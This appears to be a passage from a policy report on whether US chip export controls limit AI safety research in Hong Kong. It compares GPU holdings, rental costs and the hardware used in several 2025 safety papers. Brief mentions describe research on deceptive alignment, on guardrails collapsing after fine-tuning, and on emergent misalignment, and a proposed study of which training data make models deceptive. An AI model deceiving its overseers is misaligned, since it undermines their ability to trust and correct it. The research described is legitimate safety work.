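Hong Kong as a whole is closer in computing power to the makers of open-weight models. If the AISC has the equivalent of about 3,000 H800s, it has more computing power than the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3. The French company Mistral trained its Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 newer Nvidia GPUs, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The AISC might do the same amount of work in six months, but only if Cyberport gave the whole center to one project. The normal maximum for a project is 80 GPUs.

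These models are much easier to run than to train. The table shows how many H800 nodes each one needs to run at 4 bits per parameter, and how many H800s full fine-tuning would take, not counting memory for activations.

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Memory at 4 bits | Nodes to run it | H800s for full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 142 GB | 1 | 57 |
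| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 372 GB | 1 | 149 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 500 GB | 1 | 200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB | 2 | 320 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB | 3 | 560 |

Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives the size of GLM-5.2, which is made by the Chinese company Z.ai. *Kimi K3*, the model card from Moonshot AI, gives the size of that company's model. The memory figure for Kimi K3 is the actual download size, which Willison reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). It is about a tenth more than the simple formula gives, and the other models may also need somewhat more memory than the table shows.

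One account on the SuperPOD could run four copies of Kimi K3 at once. Fully fine-tuning it would take more GPU memory than the entire cluster has, so adapters are the practical choice for models much larger than V4-Flash. The H800's age does not seem to be an obstacle. NVIDIA says that software to run DeepSeek-V4 on chips of the H800's generation was available from the day the model was released, and Moonshot AI tested Kimi K3 on the closely related H200, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

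A lab may not need the largest models. In late October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 were the strongest models with downloadable weights on Artificial Analysis's (2026) index of model ability. If they are about as large as their predecessors in the table, each would run on one node. The best closed model scored at least 12 points higher on the index, so a lab that works only on its own hardware studies somewhat weaker systems than most people use.

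### Safety tasks by hardware tier

The table gives the largest model for each task, in billions (B) or trillions (T) of parameters. Except for Kimi K3 and training from scratch, these sizes leave a quarter of GPU memory free for activations and long inputs. The last column is theoretical, because HKUST does not let one account use the whole cluster.

| Task | One H800 | One node (8) | 96 H800s | All 440 H800s |
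|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score a model's answers or read its activations | 30B at 16 bits, 120B at 4 bits | 240B at 16 bits, 960B at 4 bits | Kimi K3 (2.8T), four copies | Kimi K3, 18 copies |
| Test the effects of fine-tuning with adapters | 100B at 4 bits | 850B at 4 bits | Kimi K3 | Several versions of Kimi K3 at once |
| Test the effects of full fine-tuning | 4B | 30B | 360B | 1.6T |
| Train all parameters by reinforcement learning, with a judge of the same size | 3B | 20B | 260B | 1.2T |
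| Train a model from scratch in three days to test the effects of its data | 0.9B | 2.6B | 9B | 19B |

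## What have Hong Kong's safety papers used, and are export controls what limits them?

The largest machine named in three Hong Kong safety papers from 2025 is a single node of eight H800s. One account on HKUST's SuperPOD can use twelve times as many GPUs, and most comparable papers from the United States and Singapore used fewer than eight. Money and the choice of research question therefore seem to explain the scale of an individual lab's work better than export controls do. The controls matter more for the large machines that universities share, and their effect will grow each year as the H800s age.

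### Three papers from 2025

All three papers are about the safety of language models, and the first and last authors of each work at a Hong Kong university (the last author is usually the senior one). This is a convenience sample. It is far too small to give an average for the city, and two of the papers come from HKUST, which has the best cluster. But it covers three common kinds of work:

- Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLawBench*, tested how well finished models know the law on matters of safety.
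- Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, trained a small model to recognize breaches of privacy and AI law.
- Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied what changes inside a model when it learns to refuse harmful requests.

The table follows each paper's description of its experiments. B stands for billions of parameters.

| Paper | University | Partners | Largest model trained | Largest model used | GPUs | Closed models |
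|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | HKUST | Peking University | None | DeepSeek-V3 and R1, 685B | Not given | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Hu and colleagues | HKUST | Huawei, South China University of Technology | 7B | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 8 H800 | GPT-4o |
| Pan and colleagues | CityUHK | Harbin Institute of Technology, Microsoft | 8B | Llama 3.1, 405B | Not given | None named |

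(The two sizes for DeepSeek-R1 refer to the same model. The larger one includes an auxiliary module.)

Two of the three descriptions name no hardware, and none gives GPU-hours. Such omissions are common in the field. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of leading conference papers on language processing, found that 57 percent of papers from 2025 named a GPU model and 49 percent also gave the number of GPUs, up from about 30 and 15 percent in 2020. Anyone measuring the effect of chip controls from published papers will therefore lack about half of the data.

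### Testing finished models

Cao and colleagues collected legal materials from mainland China and Hong Kong and turned them into 24,860 multiple-choice questions and 1,106 open-ended ones. The questions cover subjects from public safety and domestic violence to data protection and animal welfare. Three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, helped write and label them. People then checked 600 of the multiple-choice questions and judged 89.8 percent to be sound.

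The team put the questions to 20 models, 18 of them open-weight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 80.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, GPT-4o got 80.3 percent, and DeepSeek-V3, the best open-weight model, got 79.7 percent. The average was 68.8 percent.

This testing cost little, even though it required many answers. The team asked the multiple-choice questions once without examples, then with one to five examples, and five more times with slightly more random answers. If every model went through all 11 rounds, they gave about 5.5 million answers in total. If each question or example was 200 tokens long, the input for one model would total about 129 million tokens and cost about US$260 at an illustrative price of US$2 per million.

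The open-weight models would also have fit easily on Hong Kong's hardware. Twelve of the 18 fit on one H800 at 16 bits per parameter, and four others need two to four cards. The remaining two, both DeepSeek models, need a second node at 8 bits per parameter but not at 4. The most demanding part of the study would have taken 16 GPUs, a sixth of the SuperPOD limit for one account.

Its dependence on closed models was a greater weakness. GPT-4o also judged the open questions, choosing the better of two answers. Its choices matched those of human judges 82.2 percent of the time on average, but only 66.7 percent for one pair of weak models. Cao and colleagues list their access to GPT-4o and Claude as "API" but do not name the service that provided it. Anthropic served neither Hong Kong nor mainland China, so a partner in Beijing would not have solved the problem of access to Claude.

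In their limitations section, Cao and colleagues discuss the narrow range of legal systems they covered but do not mention a lack of computing power. Their funding included an HKUST start-up fund, a public research grant and government money for a Hong Kong center for generative AI.

### Training a small model on one node

Hu and colleagues wanted a model that could decide whether the law permits a particular use of personal data or of an AI system. They used the European Union's data protection regulation and AI Act and the US law on health privacy. The work had four steps:

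1. They took 6,348 legal cases with known outcomes from an existing collection and set aside a fifth of them for testing.
2. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to reason through the other 5,080 and kept the answers that passed an automatic check.
3. They fine-tuned OpenThinker-7B, an open-weight model, on this reasoning.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model earned one point for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one.

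The finished model judged 88.3 percent of the test cases correctly, averaged across the three laws. DeepSeek-R1, which is almost a hundred times larger, scored 86.5 percent, and OpenThinker-7B scored 79.7 percent before the extra training. Most of the gain came from the third step, which takes little computing power. Reinforcement learning added less than a percentage point on this test, but 3.6 points on another test about who was sending what information to whom.

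Eight H800s were more than enough. The team scored answers with a simple rule, so it did not need a judge model in memory. This kind of reinforcement learning also trains a second model, the critic, which estimates how well an answer is going. If the critic was the same size as the main model, the two took up about 224 GB, and the usual extra copies of the main model took up another 28 GB. The eight H800s have 640 GB between them, so the team could probably have trained a model nearly twice as large.

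The training was probably short as well. One pass through the 5,080 examples would take less than five minutes of arithmetic at 40 percent efficiency, even if every example had the maximum length of 4,096 tokens. In the reinforcement learning step, a node that generates 10,000 tokens per second could write one answer to every case in about 17 minutes. Real runs are slower and researchers repeat them, but the work would still take days rather than months. PolyU lists eight H800s at Science Park for HKD 11,520 (about US$1,500) a day.

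Hu and colleagues do not say who owned the GPUs. The number and type of GPUs match one SuperPOD node, but Huawei, which employs three members of the team, could also have supplied them. Either way, the export rules influenced which chip the team used, but probably not how many it used.

### Partners on the mainland and abroad

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests and compared its internal activations before and after. They found that several directions in those activations control whether the model refuses a request, not just one, as is commonly thought. One direction dominates, and smaller ones represent recognizable features such as a fictional setting. After the training, the model's average harmfulness score fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

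This too takes little hardware. Fully fine-tuning a model of that size needs about 128 GB of GPU memory, not counting activations, which two H800s can provide. The team recorded activations for only one token per request, so 10,000 requests would produce less than 3 GB of data. The team used the largest model in the study, Llama 3.1 405B, only to generate example answers, and could have rented access to it from a cloud service.

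The partners are more relevant to export controls than the hardware. Three of the six authors work at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the US Entity List. If CityUHK obtained H200s under the January 2026 rule, those three could not use the chips, so CityUHK would have to keep them off the new server or do the joint work on older machines. Because so many Hong Kong researchers have mainland co-authors, such restrictions could be a real drawback even when BIS grants a license.

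Hong Kong researchers also join projects that they do not lead. Two of the HKUST researchers behind *SafeLawBench* co-wrote *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025), which has a first author at Peking University. The project aims to train models to notice deception in their own reasoning before they answer. A Hong Kong researcher can take part in such a study without using any GPUs in Hong Kong.

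*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) has an American first author and a co-author at CUHK. The team used 24 GPUs: two nodes with eight A800s each and a third with eight L40s. The safety training took about ten hours on eight GPUs, or about 80 GPU-hours, the largest training run with a published duration among these five papers. Nvidia made the A800 for the Chinese market, so at least part of the work probably ran on machines in mainland China or Hong Kong.

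### What safety papers elsewhere have used

Researchers at universities that could buy any Nvidia chip have worked on a similar scale. Five examples from 2025 come from the United States:

- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains a model to be helpful while keeping harmful output under a fixed limit.
- *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) trains a guardrail that steers an AI agent back to safety instead of just stopping it.
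- *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares a misaligned model with its normal versions.
- *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) trains models to consider the long-term consequences of their advice.
- *MrGuard* (2025) trains a filter that detects harmful requests in many languages.

From Singapore, *GuardReasoner* (2025) describes a filter that gives reasons for its decisions.

| Paper | Model | GPUs | Time |
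|---|---|---|---|
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | 7B (the part that scores harm) | 4 A100 | 232–240 GPU-hours |
| *From Refusal to Recovery* | 1B, with adapters | 1 RTX 4090 | 66 hours |
| *Re-Emergent Misalignment* | 32B, analysis only | 1 to 3 A100 | – |
| *Beyond Reactive Safety* | 7B and 13B | 1 H100 | At least 3 hours |
| *MrGuard* | –, with adapters | 4 A100 | – |
| *GuardReasoner* | Up to 8B | 4 H100 | – |

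None of these papers used more than four GPUs at once. The longest run, at 240 GPU-hours, would cost about HKD 4,800 (US$615) at Science Park's monthly rate, and less if the H800s finished faster than the A100s did. Like the Hong Kong papers, these are not a random sample, and papers that needed little hardware may be more likely to report the details.

Larger datasets show similar results. According to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, the median language-processing paper that reported its hardware in 2025 used GPUs with a combined peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to four A100s at 16 bits. Hu and colleagues' node is more than six times as fast. Only 11.7 percent of papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more, so a team with a full node of eight has at least as many GPUs as almost nine in ten of those papers used.

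*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers about which GPUs they could use, for how long, and how much they could spend on cloud services each month. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no cloud budget.

### GPU holdings at other universities

The GPUs available at American universities vary as much as those at Hong Kong's, though no export rule keeps American universities from buying H100s. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes one department where each researcher had a workstation with about one 48 GB GPU and shared a handful of eight-A100 nodes with colleagues. Another group had four V100s and two A10s. A third relied mostly on industry for its GPUs, including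 through US$70,000 in cloud credits from Oracle.

The chip rules have never restricted Australia in the way they restrict China. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs, mostly A100s, per 1,000 active users of university clusters there in 2024. HKUST's two clusters have 580 GPUs and would match that ratio with about 1,600 active users. Their chips are also faster than most of Australia's. CUHK's central cluster has 14 GPUs and would match the ratio with 39 active users. By this measure, a researcher at HKUST may well be better off than one in Australia, while one who has only CUHK's central cluster is much worse off.

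British academics can apply for time on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU of the H100's generation, which gives it more than twelve times as many GPUs as the SuperPOD. A single project gets only part of it, as in Hong Kong, but a large project can ask for more than any Hong Kong university owns.

### The case that the controls bind

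The best evidence that export controls limit Hong Kong's institutions comes from their purchases rather than their papers. Since HKUST acquired its H800s, the only additions it has published are weaker cards, despite heavy demand for the H800s. A university in that position would very probably have bought newer data-center chips if it could.

The Hong Kong government also has the money for a large machine. Isambard-AI cost about £225 million, or roughly HKD 2.3 billion, which is comparable to the HKD 3 billion in Hong Kong's AI subsidy scheme, although the scheme pays for the use of machines and not their construction. But Hong Kong cannot expect an order for 5,000 current Nvidia chips to be filled. Asia Business Outlook describes Cyberport's tests of Chinese GPUs as part of a trend of choosing chips more for geopolitical than technical reasons.

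The gap will widen. A B200 has more than twice the H800's TPP, and a university in London or Sydney can replace its chips when they wear out. Labs in Hong Kong that now have better hardware than most of their foreign colleagues could fall behind them if BIS has not approved replacements by 2029, when the city's H800s will be six years old.

*Nvidia H200 AI Chips Impact Chinese University Recruitment of Top Talent*, apparently a repost of a Reuters investigation, reports that the number of high-end chips at mainland universities also directly affects whom they can recruit. One professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertises that his laboratory owns eight H200s. The mainland institutions that compete with Hong Kong for students are under the same US rules, but some get the chips anyway. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from the Washington research group C4ADS, lists examples from Chinese government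 documents of July 2025 to January 2026, including a contract for four A100s at a state telecommunications academy and one for restricted Nvidia networking equipment at Peking University's health science center. If Hong Kong's universities follow the rules more carefully than those buyers do, the rules restrict them more.

### The case that money runs out first

A lab with HKD 1 million (about US$128,000) to spend on computing could rent one node of eight H800s for 260 days at Science Park's monthly rate of about HKD 20 per GPU-hour. That is enough time to repeat the longest of the American training runs more than 200 times. If the lab rented 96 GPUs, the SuperPOD limit for one account, the money would last 22 days. A full year would cost nearly HKD 17 million. Even with HKUST's subsidies, a lab would need a very large grant to keep that many running.

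Even without export controls, the lab could not afford a server with eight H200s. In late 2025, before the price tripled, one cost about 2 million yuan on the mainland, more than twice the lab's whole budget. The controls are therefore not what keeps the lab from buying one, though they may have kept its university from doing so.

Rental prices do not suggest a severe shortage either. If the controls had made fast chips scarce in Hong Kong, researchers there should be paying more than researchers elsewhere. But the AISC's list price of HKD 55 an hour is about what Amazon charged for an H100 in the United States in 2025, and Science Park charges less than half that. These prices are limited evidence, because public bodies set them and may charge less than their costs.

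The AISC provides a more direct test of whether a lack of chips is holding back the city's safety researchers, because it has had spare capacity and unspent subsidies. Other academics have used them. *Supercomputing sparks AI innovation* features a team in HKU's electrical engineering department that built a system for generating 3D scenes in real time. If a lack of chips were holding back safety researchers, the named projects would probably include some on language model safety, but none are. The center's isolation and the applicant's share of the cost may have deterred some safety researchers. PolyU recommends the center's small plan to its researchers only "if budget is permitted" and tells them to check carefully whether they can work within the technical limits.

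### Queues and who gets the GPUs

Export controls are only part of the reason for long queues. HKUST cannot simply buy more H800s, but researchers on American campuses, where the controls don't apply, wait too. One participant in the National Science Foundation's workshop reported that large jobs on shared campus machines wait a long time in the queue and never run. Another found that sharing breaks down before conference deadlines, when everybody needs the GPUs at once. Lifting the controls would shorten Hong Kong's queues only if the universities then paid for more chips.

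Officials also decide how to divide the available computing power. MLex's *Hong Kong's AI institute plans centralized approach to computing resources* reports that the government will manage computing centrally at a planned AI institute, despite arguments that giving researchers their own GPUs would attract better people. Central management usually keeps expensive chips busier, but a safety lab often needs a few GPUs at short notice to follow up an odd result. A committee or a queue is bad at providing that, whatever the make of chip.

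### Closed models and the choice of questions

Company policy limits a different part of the work, the use of proprietary models. Two of the three Hong Kong papers used GPT-4o, and one of them also used Claude and Gemini. DeepSeek-V3 scored less than a point below Claude on the multiple-choice test in *SafeLawBench*. With more GPUs, labs could often use an open-weight model of that quality to write questions or judge answers, but they would still need access to Claude to study how it behaves.

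Many good safety questions need little computing. Besides the three papers, another example is an analysis that HKBU TMLR Group, a machine learning group at Hong Kong Baptist University, lists among its main work of 2025. It examines how "unlearning" methods, which make a model forget selected material, affect the rest of the model's performance. The method compares gradients, and researchers can learn a lot from it on models of modest size. More hardware also does not automatically bring academic rewards, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*.

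However, researchers' choice of questions depends partly on the computing power they have. They choose projects they expect to finish, and a doctoral student who has never had more than eight GPUs will not propose a study that needs 200. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* notes that academics have often responded to limited resources with creativity. The papers they publish then make it look as if they had everything they needed. Published papers don't show the studies that nobody attempted, which is the main weakness of any argument based on the scale of existing work, including the one made here from American and Singaporean papers.

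Comparing Hong Kong with Singapore over time would be more convincing. Both have well-funded universities that publish in the same conferences, but until November 2026 suppliers could send advanced chips to Singapore on much easier terms. If the hardware used in Hong Kong's papers fell behind Singapore's after October 2023, but not before, the controls would be the most likely reason. A researcher could check this by sorting the existing data on conference papers by city, allowing for the half of papers that don't include GPU numbers.

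On present evidence, the main limit on an ordinary safety paper is the choice of question, because a lab can afford to rent the computing it needs. Once a project needs dozens of GPUs for weeks, money usually becomes the limit. Export controls become the main obstacle when a university or the government wants to build something on the scale of Isambard-AI. For a study of an American closed model, large or small, the deciding factor is company policy.

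### Questions that stay out of reach

Some safety research is too expensive for academics anywhere. No university can train a model as large as those leading companies sell, for example to test whether removing dangerous material from its training data makes it safer. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none from academia. The computing power used to train such models has doubled about every five months. At that rate, a machine twelve times as large as the SuperPOD would make up for only 18 months of growth.

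Hardware does not give researchers access to the internal workings of closed models. Pan and colleagues could compare a model's activations before and after safety training because Meta had published the model's parameters. A researcher in Hong Kong, Oxford or Stanford needs the company's cooperation to do the same for GPT or Claude. Researchers also need that cooperation to study how a company trains its models to be safe, or to test a model before its release.

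Other questions are too expensive for a single lab to study but could be studied jointly. For example, researchers could train ten 9-billion-parameter models, each on slightly different data, to see which data make a model deceptive. At three days each on 96 H800s, all ten would take a month and cost about HKD 1.4 million at Science Park's rate. A few labs with a joint grant could do that on chips already in Hong Kong, if HKUST or Cyberport gave them computing time.

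Fully fine-tuning a model as large as Kimi K3 is harder because it needs at least 560 H800s. A Hong Kong university could lawfully rent 560 H100s abroad if the provider accepted it as a customer, since that number is below the threshold in the November 2026 rule. At Amazon's 2025 price, the rental would cost more than US$90,000 a day, which few safety labs in any country could afford.
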